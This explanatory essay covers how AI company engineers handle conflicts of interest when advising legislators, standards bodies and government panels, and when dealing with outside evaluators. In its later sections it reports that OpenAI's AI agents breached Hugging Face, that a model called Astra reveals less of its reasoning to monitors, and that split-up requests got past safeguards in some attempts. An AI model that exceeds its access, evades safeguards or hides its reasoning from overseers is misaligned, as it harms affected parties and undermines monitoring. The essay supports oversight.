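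Dissenters should be just as careful when they speak about their colleagues. "Most of the safety team thinks this threshold is too high" is a factual claim, and an engineer who has talked to five friends doesn't know whether it is true. It would be more honest to say that five people on a team of 40 agreed and that the others had not been asked. Dissenters should also declare any shares they hold and other interests, such as a job offer from a competitor or membership of a group that campaigns for a slowdown.

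It is less clear whether a dissenter has to tell the company first. Bok's rule that whistleblowers should try internal routes first concerns accusations, and an engineer who disagrees about a bill isn't accusing anyone. But telling the company first can have practical advantages. Anthropic agreed to revise its draft within two days of the leak, which suggests that some of the faults were easy to fix. An engineer who had seen the draft in September and explained the problem with "imminent" might have got it changed before any legislator relied on it. If the policy team had refused, the engineer would at least have known its reasons and could have passed them on accurately.

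The engineer could discuss the draft itself freely once Politico had published it. A lawyer's memo about how to negotiate with Congress should ordinarily stay private, because a company needs confidential advice as much as anyone else does and the engineer can criticise the bill without it. But if the memo said that the company had chosen the threshold because no test could ever meet it, while its lobbyists were assuring Congress that the rule would stop dangerous models, the memo would be evidence of deception. The engineer would then be considering whether to report wrongdoing, and should get legal advice and use a protected channel rather than send the aide a quick reply.

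Legislators can make honest dissent easier by asking, when a company's lobbyist makes a technical claim, which engineer supplied it, what caveats came with it and whether anyone on the team disagreed. A company with a sound claim should be able to answer within a day. If the lobbyist had said that tests take months, an engineer who ran them in three weeks could correct the claim when the company asked for these details.

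## Company engineers on advisory bodies and standards committees

An engineer on a committee can influence the rules for years, often while the employer pays for the time, whereas one who answers a legislative aide's question may influence one bill. The aide can at least ask whom the engineer works for, but people who read a finished standard seldom know who wrote it. The committee therefore has to decide beforehand whether it wants the engineer's own judgment or the company's position.

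### Representatives and impartial advisers

An advisory body or standards committee can appoint a company expert either as a representative, who openly speaks for the employer or the industry, or as an impartial adviser, who owes the body independent judgment. Nobody expects a representative to be neutral, so the body keeps the process fair by also appointing people with opposing interests. An adviser's salary and shares create a conflict of interest, which the body has to disclose, limit or remove. Either role is honest if everyone knows which one the expert has. The danger is that a member introduced as an independent expert will defend the employer.

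The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise US federal agencies and requires their membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented. An agency can appoint an outsider as either a representative or a special government employee. Representatives are not government employees, and the federal conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to them. Special government employees are officials whom the agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. They must report their financial interests and are subject to a criminal conflict-of-interest statute.

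That statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of their spouse, minor children, employer and any company with which they are negotiating for a job. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. A "particular matter" is narrower than policy in general. Advice on whether the country should spend more on science would not count, but advice on a rule for a handful of frontier developers would, because it concerns a small, identifiable group.

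*18 U.S.C. § 208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest* lets an agency waive its ban if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity, and lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt whole classes of interest as "too remote or too inconsequential". For advisory committee members, the appointing official may also grant an exception by certifying that the need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict. One exemption lets committee members advise on general rules that affect their employer only as part of a class. It covers their interest in keeping their jobs, but not their shares in the employer.

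Suppose an agency sets up a committee on whether frontier developers must test models before their own staff use them, and appoints two engineers from the same company. One serves as a representative and is free to argue against the rule. The other serves as a special government employee and owns $400,000 of the company's unlisted shares, and would have to sell them, obtain a waiver or recuse themselves from the question.

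This gives agencies an incentive to call everybody a representative. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2004 that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted them for their own expertise, and so had never checked them for conflicts of interest. The role should depend on what the committee wants to learn. It needs representatives to find out what the industry would accept, but an impartial adviser to judge whether three weeks of testing is enough.

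### Individuals on company time

Most technical standards bodies seat engineers as individuals, even though employers often pay their salaries and travel costs while they do the work.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for the internet, and one of its groups is working on how websites can tell AI companies whether they may use the sites' content. Anyone may take part, and the IETF describes participants as individual contributors "rather than … formal representatives of organizations". Moonesamy (2014), in *IETF Guidelines for Conduct*, asks them to seek "the best solution for the whole Internet", not for one vendor, and never to knowingly contribute text that would make a standard technically worse. Participants frown on anyone who claims to speak for an employer, according to the IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*. Under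 the IETF's *Note Well*, people who know that they, their employer or their sponsor own a patent covering a contribution must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. This requirement is firmer, and compliance with it is much easier to check than a participant's motives.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) requires each project to choose whether people participate as individuals or as representatives of organisations. Under the individual method, IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026) forbids people to act or vote on "any direction from any other person or organization, including an employer or client", regardless of their contracts. Anyone who cannot comply must stop taking part. Under the entity method, participants are representatives and may follow the instructions of the organisation that appointed them. They must also name their employer and their affiliation separately. IEEE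 SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation* explains that consultants should list the client as their affiliation, so that a company cannot conceal its involvement by using a consulting firm.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards together. National standards bodies appoint the experts in ISO and IEC working groups. Under the joint rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), these experts act "in a personal capacity and not as the official representative" of whoever appointed them. National bodies present their countries' positions later, when they comment and vote. Group leaders and project leaders must also set aside their national position, but the same clauses do not mention their employer's position, which is at least as likely to bias someone who works for an AI company.

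A rule requiring independence gives an engineer a good reason to refuse an instruction. If a manager tells an engineer to vote against a testing requirement in an IEEE project that uses the individual method, the engineer can reply that obeying would mean leaving the project. But IEEE SA's ban on retaliation applies to participants, and the manager may not be one.

An employer also rarely needs to give instructions. Suppose ten engineers at a company are qualified to join a committee, and two of them favour strict testing. If the company pays for one of the other eight to go, that engineer can vote sincerely and still vote the way the company wants. Under the entity method, everyone at least knows whose view they are hearing, but the committee loses whatever the engineer would have said without instructions.

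### The definition of risk in a European standard

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to run a quality management system. The Act leaves the details to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law.

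Much of the argument over quality management concerned the definition of "risk". The existing international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, treats risk as something that happens to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a lender's system wrongly rejects 500 applicants a year. Complaints cost the lender €100,000, and fixing the system would cost €1 million. The lender can reasonably leave the fault alone if "risk" means the effect on its business, but if the term means harm to people, the 500 rejections are the problem, however little they cost the lender.

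An employer's interests can enter a standard through its first draft. Under the ISO/IEC rules, whoever proposes a standard nominates the project leader and should try to supply a draft. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve the proposal, and at least four or five must send experts. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and later became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. This doesn't show that Microsoft chose the definition, since ISO/IEC editors have to follow their group's instructions. One expert who sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until it came up in a regulatory setting.

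The next opportunity comes in the working group, which works by consensus. The same expert described a "big push" from large American companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. Their motive was reasonable, since a company that sells in 50 countries would rather follow one standard than two, and its customers save money as well. But one company's employees can make it look as if many countries agree. Another expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on the European standard for over a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

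The European Commission had observers present and reached its own conclusion. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that it had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because of the standard's concept of risk. The committee wrote a separate standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), lists terms taken from the AI Act separately from those for management systems.

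National committees then took part in a public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Countries could vote and comment, while partner organisations could only comment. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees and argue for the same change in each. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present their committee's agreed position, but they usually help to form it, and they choose how enthusiastically to present it.

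The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, the first cited for the AI Act. The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 did not get it, though they had editors, delegates and a finished text. The Commission's willingness to reject that text probably mattered more than the independence of committee members.

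An engineer in the working group could have supported ISO/IEC 42001 and still given candid input. The engineer would only have had to say that their employer already followed the standard and would save money if Europe adopted it, and that the standard's definition of risk would let a company leave some harms to customers unaddressed.

### The dispute over industry's seats

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted JTC 21's members. No public list existed, so it searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society groups. Its headline figure of 55% combines company staff and consultants. Without the consultants, the companies' share is 38%, so the claim of a majority depends on whom the consultants were working for, which they do not have to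 declare publicly. The Commission put the total membership at more than 200, so the sample also left out dozens of people.

The Commission's account of the membership has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most members came from industry and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. In February 2026 it cited an internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have used different categories. The questionnaire results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission gave no response rate.

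Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. However, an association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on quality and risk management, so the large companies do not hold every important post.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and adopt rules like those for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put the last suggestion to the Commission. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying such a rule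 to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the work of "much needed technical industry expertise".

This is a good argument against excluding companies, because people who have never tested a large model are likely to write tests that are impossible to run or easy to pass, and companies are the main users of the standards. But it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because experts know just as much when their employers are disclosed. It also leaves out part of the Commission's own system. The Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups require people appointed in a personal capacity to be independent, but they also let organisations and interest groups send representatives, who have to appear in the EU's public register of lobbyists. The Commission could ask for the same openness from companies in JTC 21 without asking their engineers to be neutral.

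Confidentiality can protect engineers who disagree with their employer's position. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, for example, forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. That protection is a reason to leave names out of the minutes. It is a much weaker reason to hide who attended, and IEEE SA requires everyone to declare an affiliation.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission monitored the standards bodies and would review the substance of what they wrote. But she urged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the EU's highest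 court has said the public may see finished standards, but has not yet decided about minutes or lists of participants.

### Who may advise on AI

Bodies that advise governments on AI have made different choices about company staff.

| Body | Who is barred | What is disclosed | Who reviews or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Company staff could take part, but not as chairs, who had to be independent | The names of the chairs | The chairs drafted the code; the Commission and member states assessed it |
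| EU scientific panel | Anyone who is not independent of AI providers | A public declaration of interests from each expert | The Commission's AI Office manages conflicts |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN staff, and more than two people from any one country or organisation | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | The panel writes its reports; the General Assembly appoints its members |
| International AI Safety Report | Company staff can comment, but independent experts control the text | Names and affiliations of writers and reviewers | Experts nominated by governments, with outside reviewers from industry and civil society |

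The Code of Practice explains how companies with general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Companies were asked to speak for themselves during the process, while independent academics and other experts were asked to do the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. However, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies got workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. In a later report with the campaign group LobbyControl, quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, it said large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The companies could answer that the code applies to them and that the chairs needed details companies would not reveal in front of competitors. Publishing a summary of each workshop would have met most of the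 objection without revealing those details.

The EU scientific panel has the strictest rule, with good reason. It can formally warn the AI Office that a particular model poses a systemic risk, which may lead to action against one company. An engineer at that company or its main competitor could gain or lose a great deal from the decision. Leaving the company may not remove the conflict of interest, because a former employee could still hold $2 million of its shares.

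The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise scientific evidence and make no decisions about individual companies, so they can be more open to company employees. Under the UN resolution that created the panel, members are to serve in a personal capacity. The resolution does not bar company employees, but its limit of two people per organisation prevents any one company from filling the seats. The Safety Report perhaps uses company staff in the safest way, because they can point out that a passage misdescribes how models are tested, but the independent writers decide whether they are right.

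### Part-time officers with company jobs

Some practitioners join the government without leaving their company. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. The Army expected each of them to spend about 120 hours a year advising it on adopting new technology.

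The conflicts of interest were obvious. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. About seven weeks after the ceremony, the Army combined its agreements with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Both deals must have been under discussion for some time, and no public evidence shows that any of the four influenced them.

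Under the safeguards reported at the time, the officers would not work on projects involving their employers, share information with those employers, or take part in anything from which they or their companies could profit. Section 208 also applies, because US law treats reserve officers on training duty as special government employees.

These safeguards suit contracts, which name a company, better than general advice. If an officer from an AI company advises the Army to let AI models plan its supply routes, the officer names no company, but the whole industry gains, including the officer's employer. The bar on sharing information is also hard to enforce, since officers can't forget what they learned about the Army's plans when they return to their company jobs. In defence of the scheme, the Army needs to know what current models can do, and few people with that knowledge would give up a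 senior post to advise it for 15 days a year.

Selling the shares would remove that part of the conflict, but not the part that comes from the job. Full-time officials who have to sell can usually defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot. A part-time adviser with a gain of $3 million would owe about $700,000 in federal tax in order to do three weeks' work. Governments therefore often combine partial sales with waivers. In March 2025, for example, the White House waived section 208 so that David Sacks, an investor who was its part-time adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, could work on cryptocurrency policy. Sacks and his investment firm had first sold more than $200 million of related assets. When a waiver is published, the public can at least see which interests remain.

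### When disclosure makes advice worse

Most of these bodies rely on disclosure, which takes little effort and lets experts keep taking part. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an experiment with 147 students. Some students acted as estimators and guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggested a figure to the estimators. In one group, the researchers paid advisers when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, they paid advisers more when the estimators guessed high, but they told the estimators about this incentive in only one of the two.

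| How advisers were paid | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4.00. Estimators went $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3.35 when they did not. The extra discount of $2.67 offset only two-thirds of the added exaggeration, so disclosure left the estimators worse off. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

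Later experiments show when disclosing a conflict of interest does harm and when it helps. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who were told of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when somebody else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. Many who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down and gave better advice.

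Unlike a student paid to overvalue coins in an experiment, an engineer has a reputation to lose, and colleagues on a committee can catch an exaggeration that a lone estimator would miss. Even so, the experiments suggest that a statement of interests should be only the first of a committee's checks. A committee that knows an engineer owns shares in the company still can't tell whether to read the engineer's "three months" as two months or three weeks. It needs the test log or a second engineer from another organization. The chair should also announce members' interests, so that members can doubt a colleague without seeming rude, and members should vote in private. It is better to ask candidates about their interests before appointing them, when they can still sell their shares or decline.

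The aide's engineer has less to fear from disclosure, because owning shares in the company makes a correction of its figure more believable.

### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

The best evidence about real committees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Lurie and colleagues (2006), writing in JAMA, examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting member disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members were recused. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, support for the drug under review fell somewhat in most meetings, but the majority position did not change in any of them.

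In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years by the kind of financial ties they had. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in the drug's favor. Those who served on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

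The two studies are compatible. Suppose three members of a committee of twelve have ties only to the company, and each would otherwise have an even chance of voting yes. Odds of 1.5 to 1 raise that chance to 60%, which adds 0.3 to the expected number of yes votes. Odds of 5 to 1 raise it to 83%, which adds one. In both cases, this changes the outcome only when the rest of the committee is almost evenly split.

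Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. A recount also cannot remove any influence that a member's comments had on other members' votes. Looking only at formal ties may also miss the most important incentive. A 2018 investigation in the journal Science found that 40 of 107 doctors who had served on FDA panels later received more than $10,000 from makers of the drugs they had voted to approve, or from competitors. Some of that money paid for research, and there was no evidence that anyone had promised it beforehand. But an engineer on an AI committee may also be thinking about the next job, so the committee should ask about job negotiations, which section 208 covers, and could bar members for a year or so from joining a company they have ruled on.

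These results support a narrow, strict recusal rule. An AI engineer typically has a salary and shares from one company and no ties to its competitors, the pattern associated with biased votes. That engineer should not vote on whether the employer's own model is safe enough to release. The case for recusal is weaker when a committee writes a general rule, because the rule may help or hurt every developer alike, and excluding everyone with such an interest would leave few people who have run the tests.

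Balanced membership matters more there. In Pham-Kanter's study, members with ties to several companies may have been less biased because their interests cancelled out. To get the same effect, a committee needs people with opposing interests, such as the businesses that buy AI systems and the people whom the systems might harm. Seating one engineer from each large developer would not achieve this, because those companies may all want the same thing on a testing rule. The people with opposing interests also need money to attend. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The engineer in the earlier example, with $4 million of equity over four years, earns more than twice as much a year in shares alone.

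A committee can also separate giving evidence from voting. The engineer who ran the three-week tests could present the results, declare their shares, answer informed questions, and leave before the others vote.

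## Employees who deal with outside investigators and auditors

Some employees have the job of informing outside examiners, unlike an engineer who presents test results to a committee and can return to other work the next day. The examiner needs full answers from these employees, but their employer pays them and decides, often case by case, what they may tell the examiner. AI companies have only recently created such jobs, while aircraft makers have had them for decades.

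### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a design. The law therefore lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorised representatives. If Boeing designed a new valve, one of its engineers would calculate that the valve met the safety rules, and an authorised representative, also paid by Boeing, would review the calculation and approve it on the FAA's behalf.

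The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing as its representatives, and they reported to FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing chose the representatives and its managers supervised them, while the FAA oversaw their unit as a whole. About 45 FAA staff were responsible for about 1,500 representatives, or more than 30 each.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The pressure could be as ordinary as a manager asking for a signature before a deadline. The FAA relied on these people to report problems, so their worry matters even though a survey of perceptions can't show how many of them approved something they should have rejected.

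Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some authorised representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

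In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual representatives at makers of large aircraft and to assign advisers who talk to them directly. Supervisors who threaten representatives or otherwise interfere with their work for the FAA face civil penalties. Congress also extended aviation's whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

But Boeing still pays the representatives. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of them, and 35% described problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

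### OpenAI's contact with METR

Tomek Korbak had a similar job at OpenAI without those protections. He was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR needed a knowledgeable contact because it had only six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's three researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or got them wrong.

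The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published by Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

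Greenblatt was also campaigning for companies to avoid designs that would hide their models' reasoning, and had drafted a proposal on this. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people monitor it. Mikita Balesni, who had also helped with the Hugging Face investigation, wrote a similar proposal with colleagues in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy of the proposal without company secrets.

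On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October.

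| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Testing whether models follow human intentions; a cross-company proposal on monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details |
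| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | IT had failed to remove old access; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had never knowingly exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. They urged OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers continue talking to outside experts. They also wanted clear rules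 for that contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI replied on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said it tolerates good-faith mistakes and does not fire people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

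### What the public record settles

Both sides agree that Korbak's duties included talking to METR and that disappearing Signal messages played some part in the decision. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that Korbak's use of the app was not the only reason for the decision. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about whether anyone passed confidential information to outsiders. All three researchers say they never did, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. They also disagree about the motive for the firings. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni was less sure by late October,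 when he wrote that part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules it thinks they broke. Its objection to Wang's conduct is especially unclear because a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her access to the inbox itself.

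Koch concluded that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. That fits Korbak's account well, but not Wang's, since neither side has publicly connected the executive's email with an evaluator. It partly fits Balesni's case, because his proposal to Greenblatt was separate from METR's investigation. OpenAI could have had a different justification for each dismissal, or a good reason for dismissing one person and only a pretext for dismissing another.

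thezvi accepts that legal, ethical and practical obstacles may prevent a company from explaining a dismissal in public. If the matter involves a secret design, a precise accusation might also reveal it. But by the researchers' account, OpenAI gave them nothing in writing either. Secrecy does not explain that, because they would already have known any secret they had leaked. Fear of a lawsuit is a more likely reason.

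Other employees may become more cautious regardless of who is right in the dispute. If they don't know what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to tell outsiders less. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties, but he has an interest in the dispute and no one has surveyed employees to check his claim.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI had left those warnings out of an earlier reply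 to Congress.

### Rules for the contact person

AI companies have reasons to control information strictly, whatever these researchers did. An examiner may work with several competitors, as METR now does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Espionage is a real threat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that authorities arrested a man weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings. A contact person also cannot always tell what is harmless, because two facts that reveal nothing separately may give away a design to somebody who has both.

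These are good reasons to write the rules down before an investigation starts. A company could list what its contact may always share (such as incident logs), may never share (such as customer data), and may share only with approval. It would also need to name the person who approves requests and set a deadline, perhaps two working days. If the deadline passes, the contact should be free to tell the examiner that a request is pending, so that the examiner at least knows something is missing.

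The rules should cover the purpose of a conversation as well as who is in it. Greenblatt was METR's contractor, and he also wrote a proposal about how companies should design their models. A message to him about the logs was part of the investigation, but a message about the proposal was not, even if both were sent in the same app on the same afternoon. An employee could easily assume that permission for one conversation covered the other.

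A record of permissions would help both employer and employee. Each dated entry could state what the employee may share, with whom, for what purpose and who agreed to it. If OpenAI had kept such a record, it could have confirmed or disproved Balesni's claim that he had permission. It would also have made a real breach easier to prove. Disappearing messages protect secrets if a phone is stolen, but they also destroy evidence that could clear its owner. A company that wants its staff to avoid Signal should give them an approved channel that is secure and keeps a copy.

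The contact person also needs some protection from dismissal, since the job involves asking colleagues for things they would rather keep private. If a company already needs a board committee's approval to dismiss staff who have taken concerns to directors, it could extend that rule to contact people and tell the examiner about any dismissal. The rule should not shield someone who steals from the company, so managers could still cut off the person's access immediately while the committee reviewed the evidence. The law offers little help for now, since SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a nonprofit evaluator. The agencies that OpenAI names in its reporting policy are also all public bodies.

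The contact would face less pressure if the examiner could go directly to the board. When METR wanted more access, Korbak argued for it inside the company, taking the examiner's side against his own managers. He would not have had to do this if METR could have taken the request to the board's Safety and Security Committee itself. The directors might well have agreed with the managers, but they would have known what the examiner could not see.

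Examiners can also rely less on any one person by interviewing several employees in private. Among Boeing's representatives, 29% feared the consequences of reporting pressure. If each employee has the same chance of being too worried to speak frankly, the chance that five people chosen at random are all holding back is about 0.2% (0.29^5), compared with 29% for a single contact. This assumes that each person's fear is independent of the others', but a sudden dismissal can frighten all five at once.

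### What embedded evaluators may hear from staff

On 12 September, following Amodei's pledge, Altman promised to give evaluators "employee-like access". An outside assessor with continuing access of this kind is called an embedded evaluator. Employees can normally talk to colleagues without asking a manager first, so the pledge implied that staff would also have considerable freedom to talk to evaluators.

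Anthropic announced the terms of access for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

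OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI has tighter conditions for talking to staff than Anthropic does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must approve employees in advance. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the rules on publication.

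| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees only; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything covered by technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property |
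| Publishing what staff say | METR publishes without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Disputing a redaction | METR may object publicly without revealing the withheld material | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

The requirement for confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong about another team's work, and readers might treat a published remark as an admission by the company. It also does little harm when the evaluator can check the facts itself. Suppose the engineer whose split-up requests got past the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts mentions this to Apollo. If Apollo has access to the model, it can use the tip to repeat the test and publish its own result.

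The rule does more harm when only the staff know about something, such as a manager's instruction to stop testing. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the instruction, and the question could expose whoever mentioned it, especially if only a few people heard it. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. Her worry is plausible after the October dismissals, even if OpenAI never intends to look for the source.

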